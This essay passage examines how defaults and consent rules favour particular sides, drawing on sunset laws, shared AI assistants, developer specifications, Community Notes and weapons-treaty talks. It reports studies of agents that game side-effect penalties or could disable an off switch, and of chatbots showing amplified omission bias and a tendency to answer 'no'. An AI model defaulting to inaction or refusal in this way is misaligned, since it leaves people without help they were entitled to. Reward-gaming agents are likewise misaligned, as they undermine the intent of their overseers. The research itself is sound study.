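A sunset clause also lets opponents sell their votes each time renewal comes up. Suppose E mildly dislikes the Saturday market and renewing its permit requires unanimity. She can then charge for her vote every year, not just once as with the earlier project, whereas a permanent permit would leave her no vote to sell.

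In 2001, for example, the US Congress temporarily cut income taxes, and it later extended the cuts to the end of 2012. By then Republicans controlled the House and opposed any tax increase, but without a new law almost everyone's taxes would rise. In January 2013 Congress made the cuts permanent for most people and let rates rise for the highest earners. Democrats would have had little chance of getting that increase if the original cuts had been permanent.

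Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, doubts that sunset clauses deliver the benefits their supporters expect. Supporters claim that the clauses impose fiscal discipline because each renewal makes Congress reconsider a law's cost, but Kysar argues that flaws in the legislative process prevent this. Kysar also argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they make the political process worse.

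Evidence from American states is more favorable, but only for some designs. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, find the most consistent gains where the clauses apply to whole agencies, though the gains vary considerably between states. They conclude that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators actively choose to renew. But a credible threat of expiry also makes a blocking vote valuable, so the bargaining problem becomes harder to avoid.

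A lower threshold for renewal would reduce the problem. The council could require four votes to grant a three-year market permit and three votes to renew it. The market would still need broad support to open and would be reviewed regularly, but two members could no longer end it against the wishes of the other three. If the permit were permanent and cancellation took four votes, two members could keep the market going even if the other three wanted to end it.

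## What counts as an AI system's default when people disagree

Legislators who write a sunset clause choose a default on purpose. People who share an AI assistant may never have chosen one, and its "default" can mean at least three different things:

- It takes no action, or refuses a request.
- It carries on with a standing instruction, one that somebody gave earlier and nobody has canceled.
- It does whatever its developer set it up to do when users have not told it otherwise.

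Suppose an AI assistant manages shares that five people own jointly. Four want to sell and one wants to keep the shares. If the assistant acts only with everyone's consent, it keeps them. But suppose that months ago all five told it to sell on Friday, and it will cancel that order only with everyone's consent. Then it sells the shares despite the one owner's objection. It would sell even if four of the five now wanted to keep them.

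Telling the assistant to do nothing could lead to the shares being sold or kept, depending on how the sale was set up. If the order is already with a broker, the shares will sell unless the assistant cancels it. If the assistant has to place the order itself on Friday morning, doing nothing means keeping the shares. The owners may not know which is the case.

The developer's settings can change the result again:

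| What the assistant does when the owners disagree | Result on Friday | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sells only with everyone's consent | Shares kept | Anyone who wants to keep them |
| Carries out the standing order unless everyone cancels it | Shares sold | Anyone who wants to sell |
| As shipped, asks every owner to confirm a large sale | Shares kept | Anyone who wants to keep them |
| As shipped, follows the latest instruction from any owner | Either | Whoever writes last |

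An assistant that stays out of the argument therefore still gives one side what it wants.

### Side effects and the choice of baseline

AI researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to stop artificial agents from causing unintended damage. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to add that it should not break a vase on the way. One remedy is to penalize the agent for changing the world, but this requires a baseline to measure the change against.

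Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

*r* − β*d*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the distance between the present state of the world and the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds:

| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Failure |
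|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Step-by-step inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores damage that doing nothing would also cause |

The first failure occurred in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a certain square. But eating the sushi changes the world permanently, so agents penalized for distance from the starting state took the dish off the belt. With two of the three ways of measuring that distance, they scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

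In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation under the second baseline. Several agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 here, so in both worlds a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty.

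Step-by-step inaction avoids this because it penalizes the rescue only once, when it happens, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. It needs a correction for delayed effects, since a vase the agent puts on the belt may break several steps later. Krakovna and colleagues correct for these effects by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

They also point out a remaining problem. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash at almost any moment. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to decide on the equivalent for every other task.

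The same difficulty arises with the shares. If the broker already has the sell order, an assistant that uses the starting state as its baseline has a reason to cancel the sale, because the owners still had the shares when the assistant began. Canceling the sale is the side effect if the baseline is instead what would happen if the assistant did nothing.

This work predates today's AI assistants, and its agents operated in worlds the size of a small board game. Alexander Turner and colleagues soon built on the first version of the paper. They used the step-by-step baseline and measured how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a wide range of goals. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of that baseline in a revised version of their paper. Combined with either team's measure of distance, this variant avoided the failures in the sushi and vase worlds.

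No baseline was best in every respect. In a world where the agent could disable its own off switch, every penalty based on the starting state prevented this, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible, but some penalties based on inaction failed to prevent it.

### Reading people's wishes from the present state of the world

A penalty for all change also discourages changes that people would welcome. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, propose working out which changes people would mind. They argue that when a robot arrives in a home, its residents have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase has stood unbroken in a busy room, its owner has probably been walking around it.

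For many possible sets of preferences, their method calculates how likely the person who lives there, whom they call Alice, would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it. It then selects the preferences that make the present state most likely and adds them to the robot's instructions.

The result is sometimes to act rather than leave things alone. In one simulation, Alice has put two apples from nearby trees into a basket, and the robot picks more although nobody has told it to. In another, a toy train is running and one of two batteries is missing. The robot concludes that Alice wants the train to run and uses the last battery to keep it going. Agents with a general penalty for change let the train stop unless their instructions mention it.

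Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause the same kind of interference as in the sushi restaurant, because it relies on the starting state. Shah and colleagues' results partly address this concern. In their test, an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state broke a moving toy train to keep it in one place. Their own method gave no weight to the train's position, since Alice had let it keep moving. But a train going around a track is an easier case than sushi that disappears for good.

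A more basic limit is that the present state is evidence of people's wishes only where they could have made it different. If the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken, the fact that it is intact is no evidence that she cares about it, and the robot breaks it.

That limit matters much more in a group, because members may have had no power to change an arrangement they dislike. For example, a tenant who lives with a broken heater has not shown that she likes the cold. Shah and colleagues model only one person, but they suggest that later work could treat the world as shaped by several people with different goals.

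What the assistant can infer from finding the shares unsold depends on how the five owners make decisions. Suppose each owner is equally likely to want to sell or keep the shares, independently of the others. Before the assistant looks at the account, there is a 50 percent chance that most owners want to sell. If they decide by simple majority and have recently voted, unsold shares mean that most want to keep them. If selling requires unanimity, the shares stay unsold in 31 of the 32 possible combinations of wishes, and most owners want to sell in 15 of those 31. Finding the shares unsold then lowers the chance that most want to sell only from 50 to 48 percent.

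An assistant that treated the unsold shares as evidence of what the group wants would count E's veto twice, once when the veto prevented the sale and again as a sign that everyone wanted to keep the shares. If only A knew the account's password, the unsold shares would at best be evidence of what A wants.

Shah and colleagues recognize that the preferences their method infers will usually favor the status quo and conflict with instructions to change something. They suggest the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do. That is a good answer for one person, but an assistant with five owners still needs a rule for when their replies differ.

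### Language models that prefer inaction

People often judge harm they cause more severely than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can show it too, and people increasingly ask them for advice.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers with people's in three studies, with 285, 474 and 491 participants. The first study used 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and the models were more altruistic in these than a representative sample of Americans. Others set the benefits of an action against a moral rule that forbids it. The models usually endorsed inaction in these dilemmas, and their omission bias was stronger than people's.

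The second study found the bias again, and most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, which lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers no to both "Do you leave to help?" and "Do you stay rather than help?" advises staying on the call in the first case and leaving it in the second.

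The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The models still showed both biases, but the human participants did not, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

A fourth study looked for the cause. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further, or fine-tune it, to make it a helpful chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 was biased, but the version without fine-tuning was not. Neither was Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues therefore suspect that the training that turns models into chatbots causes the bias. The evidence comes from one family of models, so it is suggestive at most. If they are right, developers can ship a model that prefers inaction without anyone having chosen that preference.

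### A test that reverses the default

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. The two dilemmas in each pair have the same possible outcomes but differ in which one happens if the person does nothing. In one pair, you owe money to a relative who is now much richer than you. In one version, you decide whether to start a repayment. In the other, you have scheduled a bank transfer for tomorrow morning and decide whether to cancel it.

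Someone who thinks you should pay answers yes to the first question and no to the second. Answering no to both leaves the debt unpaid in one version and pays it in the other. The researchers count this as omission bias, and answering yes to both as action bias. A selection of their results:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
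| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The bias varies between models and is not always toward inaction. In three model families, the larger version was less likely than the smaller one to choose inaction both times. All the models in the study are less capable than the strongest ones available in December 2026, which may do better.

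The rates also come from unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when prompted to reason from different moral theories. On average, eight models chose inaction both times in 30 percent of these pairs, compared with about 17 percent of pairs drawn at random from the full pool.

Another reason for caution is that inaction is always the answer "no" in this test. A model that tends to say no whatever the question would therefore seem to prefer inaction, and Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in most of their models. The test would better separate this tendency from a preference for inaction if "yes" meant inaction in half the questions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments.

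Lee and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the average rate of inaction both times from 30 to 14 percent, though the rate of action both times rose from 6 to 14 percent. In another variation, similar to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, they told the models to give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then give a final answer. The rate of inaction both times rose to 57 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has to answer first tends to use its later reasoning to justify that answer. The reversal test may still be a good argument, but telling a model to apply it is evidently not enough to correct a bias toward inaction.

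These experiments measure advice about dilemmas, not what an assistant does with somebody's shares. But if the owners asked a model with this bias to settle their dispute, its answer could depend on whether the sale was already scheduled. It would favor E if there were no standing order and the other four if there were one, even if the owners' reasons were the same.

### Acting on wishes that everyone would share

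A more ambitious approach is to act on what people would want under better conditions, rather than on what they now say. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the initial goal for an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

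In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters here he wants box B. For harder questions, the AI would have to predict how billions of people would change their minds, and nobody knows how to do this.

The proposal weighs how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also writes that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", because long-range predictions are unreliable. Suppose the AI found an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people eat more cheesecake now, but probably a good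 reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

Requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about is different from protecting existing arrangements. People's idealized wishes could include ending something people do now, just as most people today object to slavery, and the AI would then need less agreement to stop it. But many wishes can be described either way. E wants to prevent a sale, while A, who needs the money from it to keep her home, wants to prevent an eviction.

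Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky worries that the asymmetry would create too much inertia, making it hard to move beyond the programmers' initial solution. He concludes that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the system completely, and that the initial design should not require "unrealistic unanimity" to adopt better rules. The same concern arises when a group needs unanimity to change its own voting rule.

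He also rejects a system that would start by giving each individual separate control. He argues that a collective system could later grant such control, but the reverse would be impossible. He accepts that under a collective system, 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, but he refuses to write a bill of rights into the design because the programmers would then be imposing their own views. His safeguard is that somebody might inspect the predicted result and switch the system off.

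Yudkowsky hoped that wiser people would agree more. If they still disagreed, he thought the AI should leave options open. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should ask a programmer or shut down. He writes that until the AI's final launch, its makers can always say no, and "humanity will be no worse off than before".

That is true if the baseline is a world in which nobody built the AI. But suppose the AI could cure a disease, and most people's idealized wishes were for the cure, but enough strong objections stopped it. The objectors would get what they wanted, as E does when the shares stay unsold. The patients would be no worse off than before, but much worse off than if the AI had cured them. In general, disagreement would favor people who were doing well without the AI's help.

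Yudkowsky did not expect the status quo to last, because he thought careless AI projects would probably destroy humanity unless someone built a safe system first. If he was right, failing to agree would probably not preserve the present, so even people who were content with it had a reason to want some agreement.

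## Who gains when changing an AI system's behavior needs consent

Nobody has built the AI that Yudkowsky described, but a similar question arises with the settings of products people already use. Suppose 100 employees share an AI assistant that can record their meetings, and 70 of them want recording off. The result depends on the voting rule and on the setting the assistant arrived with:

| First setting | Simple majority | 75% rule | Unanimity |
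|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | Off | On | On |
| Recording off | Off | Off | Off |

The initial setting makes no difference under simple majority, but under the other two rules it determines the outcome, so whoever chose it gets their way. The 30 who like recording win if it starts on and lose if it starts off, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both cases.

Whoever chose the setting may not be one of the 100. It could be a software company that wants the recordings, or one that guessed what its customers would like. A company that was only guessing gains nothing from the rule, but the 30 still do. The usual reasons for protecting existing arrangements are also weak here. A setting introduced last week has not lasted long enough to show that it works well, and few people have made plans that depend on it.

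### Who sets the defaults

AI developers choose the initial settings of their models, and Frazier (2026) points out in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* that they have extensive tools for shaping how a model behaves. Two developers have published long descriptions of the behavior they want. One is Anthropic, which published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its Claude models. Anthropic calls the online edition the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

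Anthropic distinguishes between itself, operators and users. Operators are businesses that build products on Claude, and users are the people who talk to it. Operators can change Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can change them further within the operator's limits. Some examples:

| Behavior | Can an operator change it? | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting violence in fiction | Yes, can ask for it | Only as far as the operator allows |
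| Discussing the weather in an airline's app | Yes, can forbid it | No, once the operator forbids it |
| Admitting to being an AI when someone sincerely asks | No | Yes, by setting up a role-play |
| Giving serious help with a biological weapon | No | No |

If an operator and a user want different things, Claude should usually follow the operator. The exceptions include instructions to deceive users in ways that damage their interests, to keep them from getting urgent help, or to significantly harm other people. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

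Anthropic wants Claude to be more careful about requests to unlock a behavior than about requests to be more cautious. Suppose an operator has allowed swearing, and an unverified message, supposedly from the operator, asks Claude to stop. Claude can comply. If swearing were off and a similar message asked for it, Claude should be wary. This policy favors the cautious setting whether or not it is the current one, so it doesn't privilege the status quo. The policy makes sense if wrongly unlocking a behavior does more harm than wrongly restricting it. But Anthropic also writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", so the size of that difference in harm matters.

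OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last updated on August 18, 2026, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. It ranks instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that users and developers cannot override the first two levels, which contain a fairly small set of mostly prohibitive rules. The lower levels contain a larger set of defaults, which people can change. For example, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but a user who asks for insulting jokes about himself can generally have them, despite a default against abuse.

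OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that people have different values. OpenAI writes that no single institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. Anthropic wants Claude, where feasible, to act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and to take objections seriously. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that Claude's answers to questions with no universal right answer inevitably reflect certain values.

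Requiring what people could reasonably accept is a more demanding standard than following what a majority wants, but it does not give anyone a veto. Anthropic judges which objections are reasonable when it writes the constitution, and Claude does so when it answers. The standard also applies to the initial default. If 70 of 100 people object to that default, the developer cannot defend it just by pointing out that the other 30 object to the alternative.

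### Changes that developers make alone

In practice, a developer can change a model's underlying defaults without users' agreement, while users need the developer's. OpenAI's release notes give several examples from 2026. In January, it made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational. In March, it retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to newer ones. It also unintentionally reduced a model's thinking time on the "Extended" setting in January and restored the old level on February 4.

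The developer can therefore both block changes and impose them. In the earlier example of the town's grant, two councillors could stop the fountain but not build their bandstand. By contrast, an AI company can keep a setting that most users dislike or replace one that most of them like.

Who gains from a consent rule depends on who wants the change, which complicates the objection to such rules. Requiring everyone's consent protects the company's choice when only users want a change, and it protects users when only the company wants one. Suppose recording is off and the company decides to switch it on and keep the recordings. A single employee with a veto could stop this, and Rae's critics would have a good case for giving each employee a veto, since the company would otherwise impose its decision on all 100 of them.

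But a veto over every change would be a poor way to restrain a developer. One person attached to an old model could keep it running for everyone at the company's expense, or demand payment for agreeing to retire it. A veto might also stop the company from fixing a mistake like the one in January. A narrower right, such as the right to refuse new uses of one's own data, would be easier to defend.

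### OpenAI's public input exercise

In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI tried to bring the public into these decisions. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, reviewed possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each, and gave reasons. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which participants had not read, and compared the two rankings. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

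Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the model can write political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
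| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work |

OpenAI included changes based on the exercise in its September 2025 update of the Spec.

The exercise let people give their views, but OpenAI made every final decision and set no level of support that would pass a change. It also warned that changes were less likely at the higher levels of the Spec. This works like a higher threshold for the most basic rules, except that nobody outside the company knows what the threshold is.

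OpenAI also had agenda power, much like the parks manager who chose which budget to put to a vote. It chose the prompts and wrote the proposals, and it did not check the final versions with participants. The 80 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that people support the Spec as a whole. An average can also be high even if most people want something different on one issue.

OpenAI had a good reason not to treat the rankings as binding. Participants ranked replies to one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent millions of personalized messages. OpenAI says participants also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. These problems support giving people more information and time to deliberate, as OpenAI accepts, but not necessarily leaving the decision with the company.

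The deferred proposal shows how much depends on the company, since neither supporters nor opponents of the change had a vote. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all. When people objected, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

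### Community Notes and the cost of silence

The social network X gives users more power over whether to add context to a post. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm attaches a note to a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Otherwise the post stays as it is.

The algorithm uses people's past ratings to estimate their viewpoints. Leaving out terms for the average rating and for how generous each rater is, it predicts that someone will rate a note at about

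*i* + *fv*,

where *v* is the rater's viewpoint, *f* is how strongly the note appeals to one side, and *i* is the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain. The note needs a high enough *i*.

Suppose 16 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and four have a viewpoint of −1. Two notes each win over 16 of the 20:

| Note | Helpful to the 16 | Helpful to the four | *i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
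| Second | 13 | 3 | 0.78 |

Simple majority rule would treat these notes alike, but the algorithm scores the second much higher. The algorithm violates anonymity, because the result depends on who the raters are, and neutrality, because a note fails unless it gains support from both sides.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and reported in July 2025 that more than 90 percent had never been shown to the public. Not all of these were good corrections blocked by disagreement, because some notes are wrong or unnecessary and others get too few ratings.

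A 2024 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, is more informative about good notes, although its sample was small. It covered 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. Ordinary users could not see a note on 209 of those posts, or 74 percent.

When no note appears on a misleading post, its author benefits, and so does anyone who gains from people believing it. Their supporters can keep the note from appearing by rating it unhelpful or not rating it at all, without having to prove the post true. Requiring more than a simple majority also protects people who post accurately from hostile notes, which is the best argument for the rule. Under simple majority, the larger political camp could attach its own notes to everything the smaller one wrote.

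X could instead show every note unless raters from both sides rejected it. A false note would then stay up if one side liked it, so the rule would favor people who write notes over people who post. Neither default is neutral, but the current one is probably safer because anyone can write a note about anything.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have faced the same problem over weapons that can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held informal meetings from 2014, and set up a group of government experts that first met in 2017. In 2019 they adopted 11 legally non-binding guiding principles.

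By October 2026, many states wanted to move to a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then issued a draft UN mandate that allowed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and put off the draft protocol until 2028.

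Russia objected even to this, so on November 21, after an all-night session, the conference adopted a weaker mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Under the mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). After 13 years, states have agreed to start drafting rules, but any one of them can still block the result.

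Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77 percent of its parties, enough to win even under a three-quarters rule.

By default, no treaty specifically covers these weapons, although the general laws of war still apply. Delay therefore helps states that want to develop the weapons without new limits. Russia is the clearest case, but the United States also sought to block binding rules, as Bot Mutiny reported before the conference. States that support a treaty have also been free to build such weapons in the meantime, though they weren't asking for that freedom.

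However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, so Russia did not need a veto to avoid being bound. The veto let Russia stop other states from using this forum to negotiate a treaty among themselves. Those states could still negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, the United States and China have joined neither ban.

The defense of unanimity in international bodies therefore applies when the aim is to restrain the leading military powers. Their agreement is necessary under any voting rule, and a slow compromise that includes them could be worth more than a strong treaty without them. But the defense is weaker when the aim is to set a standard for everyone else, because consensus lets the states least interested in a standard decide when the work begins.

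### Personal settings and rival products

With many AI products, people can avoid a collective decision. If 70 of 100 users want short answers and 30 want chatty ones, each user can choose their own style. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone, and it lets users adjust ChatGPT's tone, warmth and use of emoji.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on people actually changing their settings. The Californian electricity customers in Bostrom and Ord's example mostly preferred whatever they already had. Suppose only one in five of the users who dislike the default ever changes it:

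| Default | Want the other style | Change it | Stay with a style they don't want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Short | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Nobody has a veto here, but the default still matters a great deal. Choosing the one most people want would leave 32 fewer people with a default they don't want, without taking anything away from the minority.

Personal settings also cannot settle questions that people have to decide together. An employee who records a meeting records everyone in it. And many people use AI through a company that has locked the settings. A passenger who wants to ask an airline's assistant about the weather cannot change the airline's instructions, and may not know about them.

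Rival products help for a similar reason. A developer that ignores what 70 percent of its users want should expect to lose some of them. But switching is harder for people who have years of conversations in one system or whose employer chose it, and switching doesn't help if all the rivals have the same default. It also doesn't help people who are affected by AI systems that others use.

### Protections that should not depend on a vote

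Suppose all 100 employees want the assistant to find a former colleague's new address so they can harass him. Even a unanimous vote would not make this acceptable, because the former colleague is affected and has no vote. Rules that protect people outside the conversation are therefore easier to defend than most defaults, and the developer does not need to show that users agree with them.

Such rules do favor one side, since the man who wants to be left alone wins and the 100 lose. But they can have the kind of justification Rae calls for. The reason for protecting him would be just as good if the assistant had originally helped people find addresses, so it does not depend on the original setting. This test is useful for other fixed rules too. If a developer would not introduce a restriction today, its existence is a poor reason to exempt it from a vote.

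Some of the rules a developer makes fixed don't pass that test. Anthropic says openly that its more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or its reputation. These can be legitimate reasons for a company to refuse something, but they protect the company. Users could fairly complain if a developer called such a rule a safety measure in order to keep it off the agenda.

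### Majority control over a billion users

Replacing the developer's judgment with a worldwide majority vote would bring other dangers. In a system with a billion users, a minority of 1 percent is ten million people. A majority could decide how the system describes the minority's religion, or whether it discusses their history at all, and the decision would apply in every country, whereas a national majority can usually impose such decisions only within its own borders.

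McGann expects minorities under majority rule to protect themselves by trading votes and joining new coalitions, but this is also less convincing when the public votes on an AI system's behavior. Legislators can make deals because they know each other and meet repeatedly, while a billion people answering a question on their phones cannot easily do so. These voters may have learned about the issue from the system they are voting on, which gives its developer a way to influence the result.

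It is also unclear who should vote. A poll of users leaves out people who cannot afford the product and people who avoid it because they dislike its defaults. OpenAI required the participants who ranked replies to read English, which excluded much of the world.

A 75% rule would not solve these problems. Ten million people are too few to block a change alone, and if the system already misrepresented them, the rule would make that harder to correct. Separate defaults for different communities, which OpenAI suggests as future work, would leave fewer people under a majority they never chose, though each community would still have its own minorities.

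These are good reasons to put some protections beyond the reach of any majority, but weaker reasons to leave everything else to developers. A company can also misrepresent ten million people, and can do so without 500 million votes. A developer could let a representative sample of users choose between defaults on matters such as an assistant's tone or how readily it discusses politics, and commit in advance to following the result. Users in the minority could keep their own preference through personal settings, and the developer's choice would no longer prevail merely because it came first.
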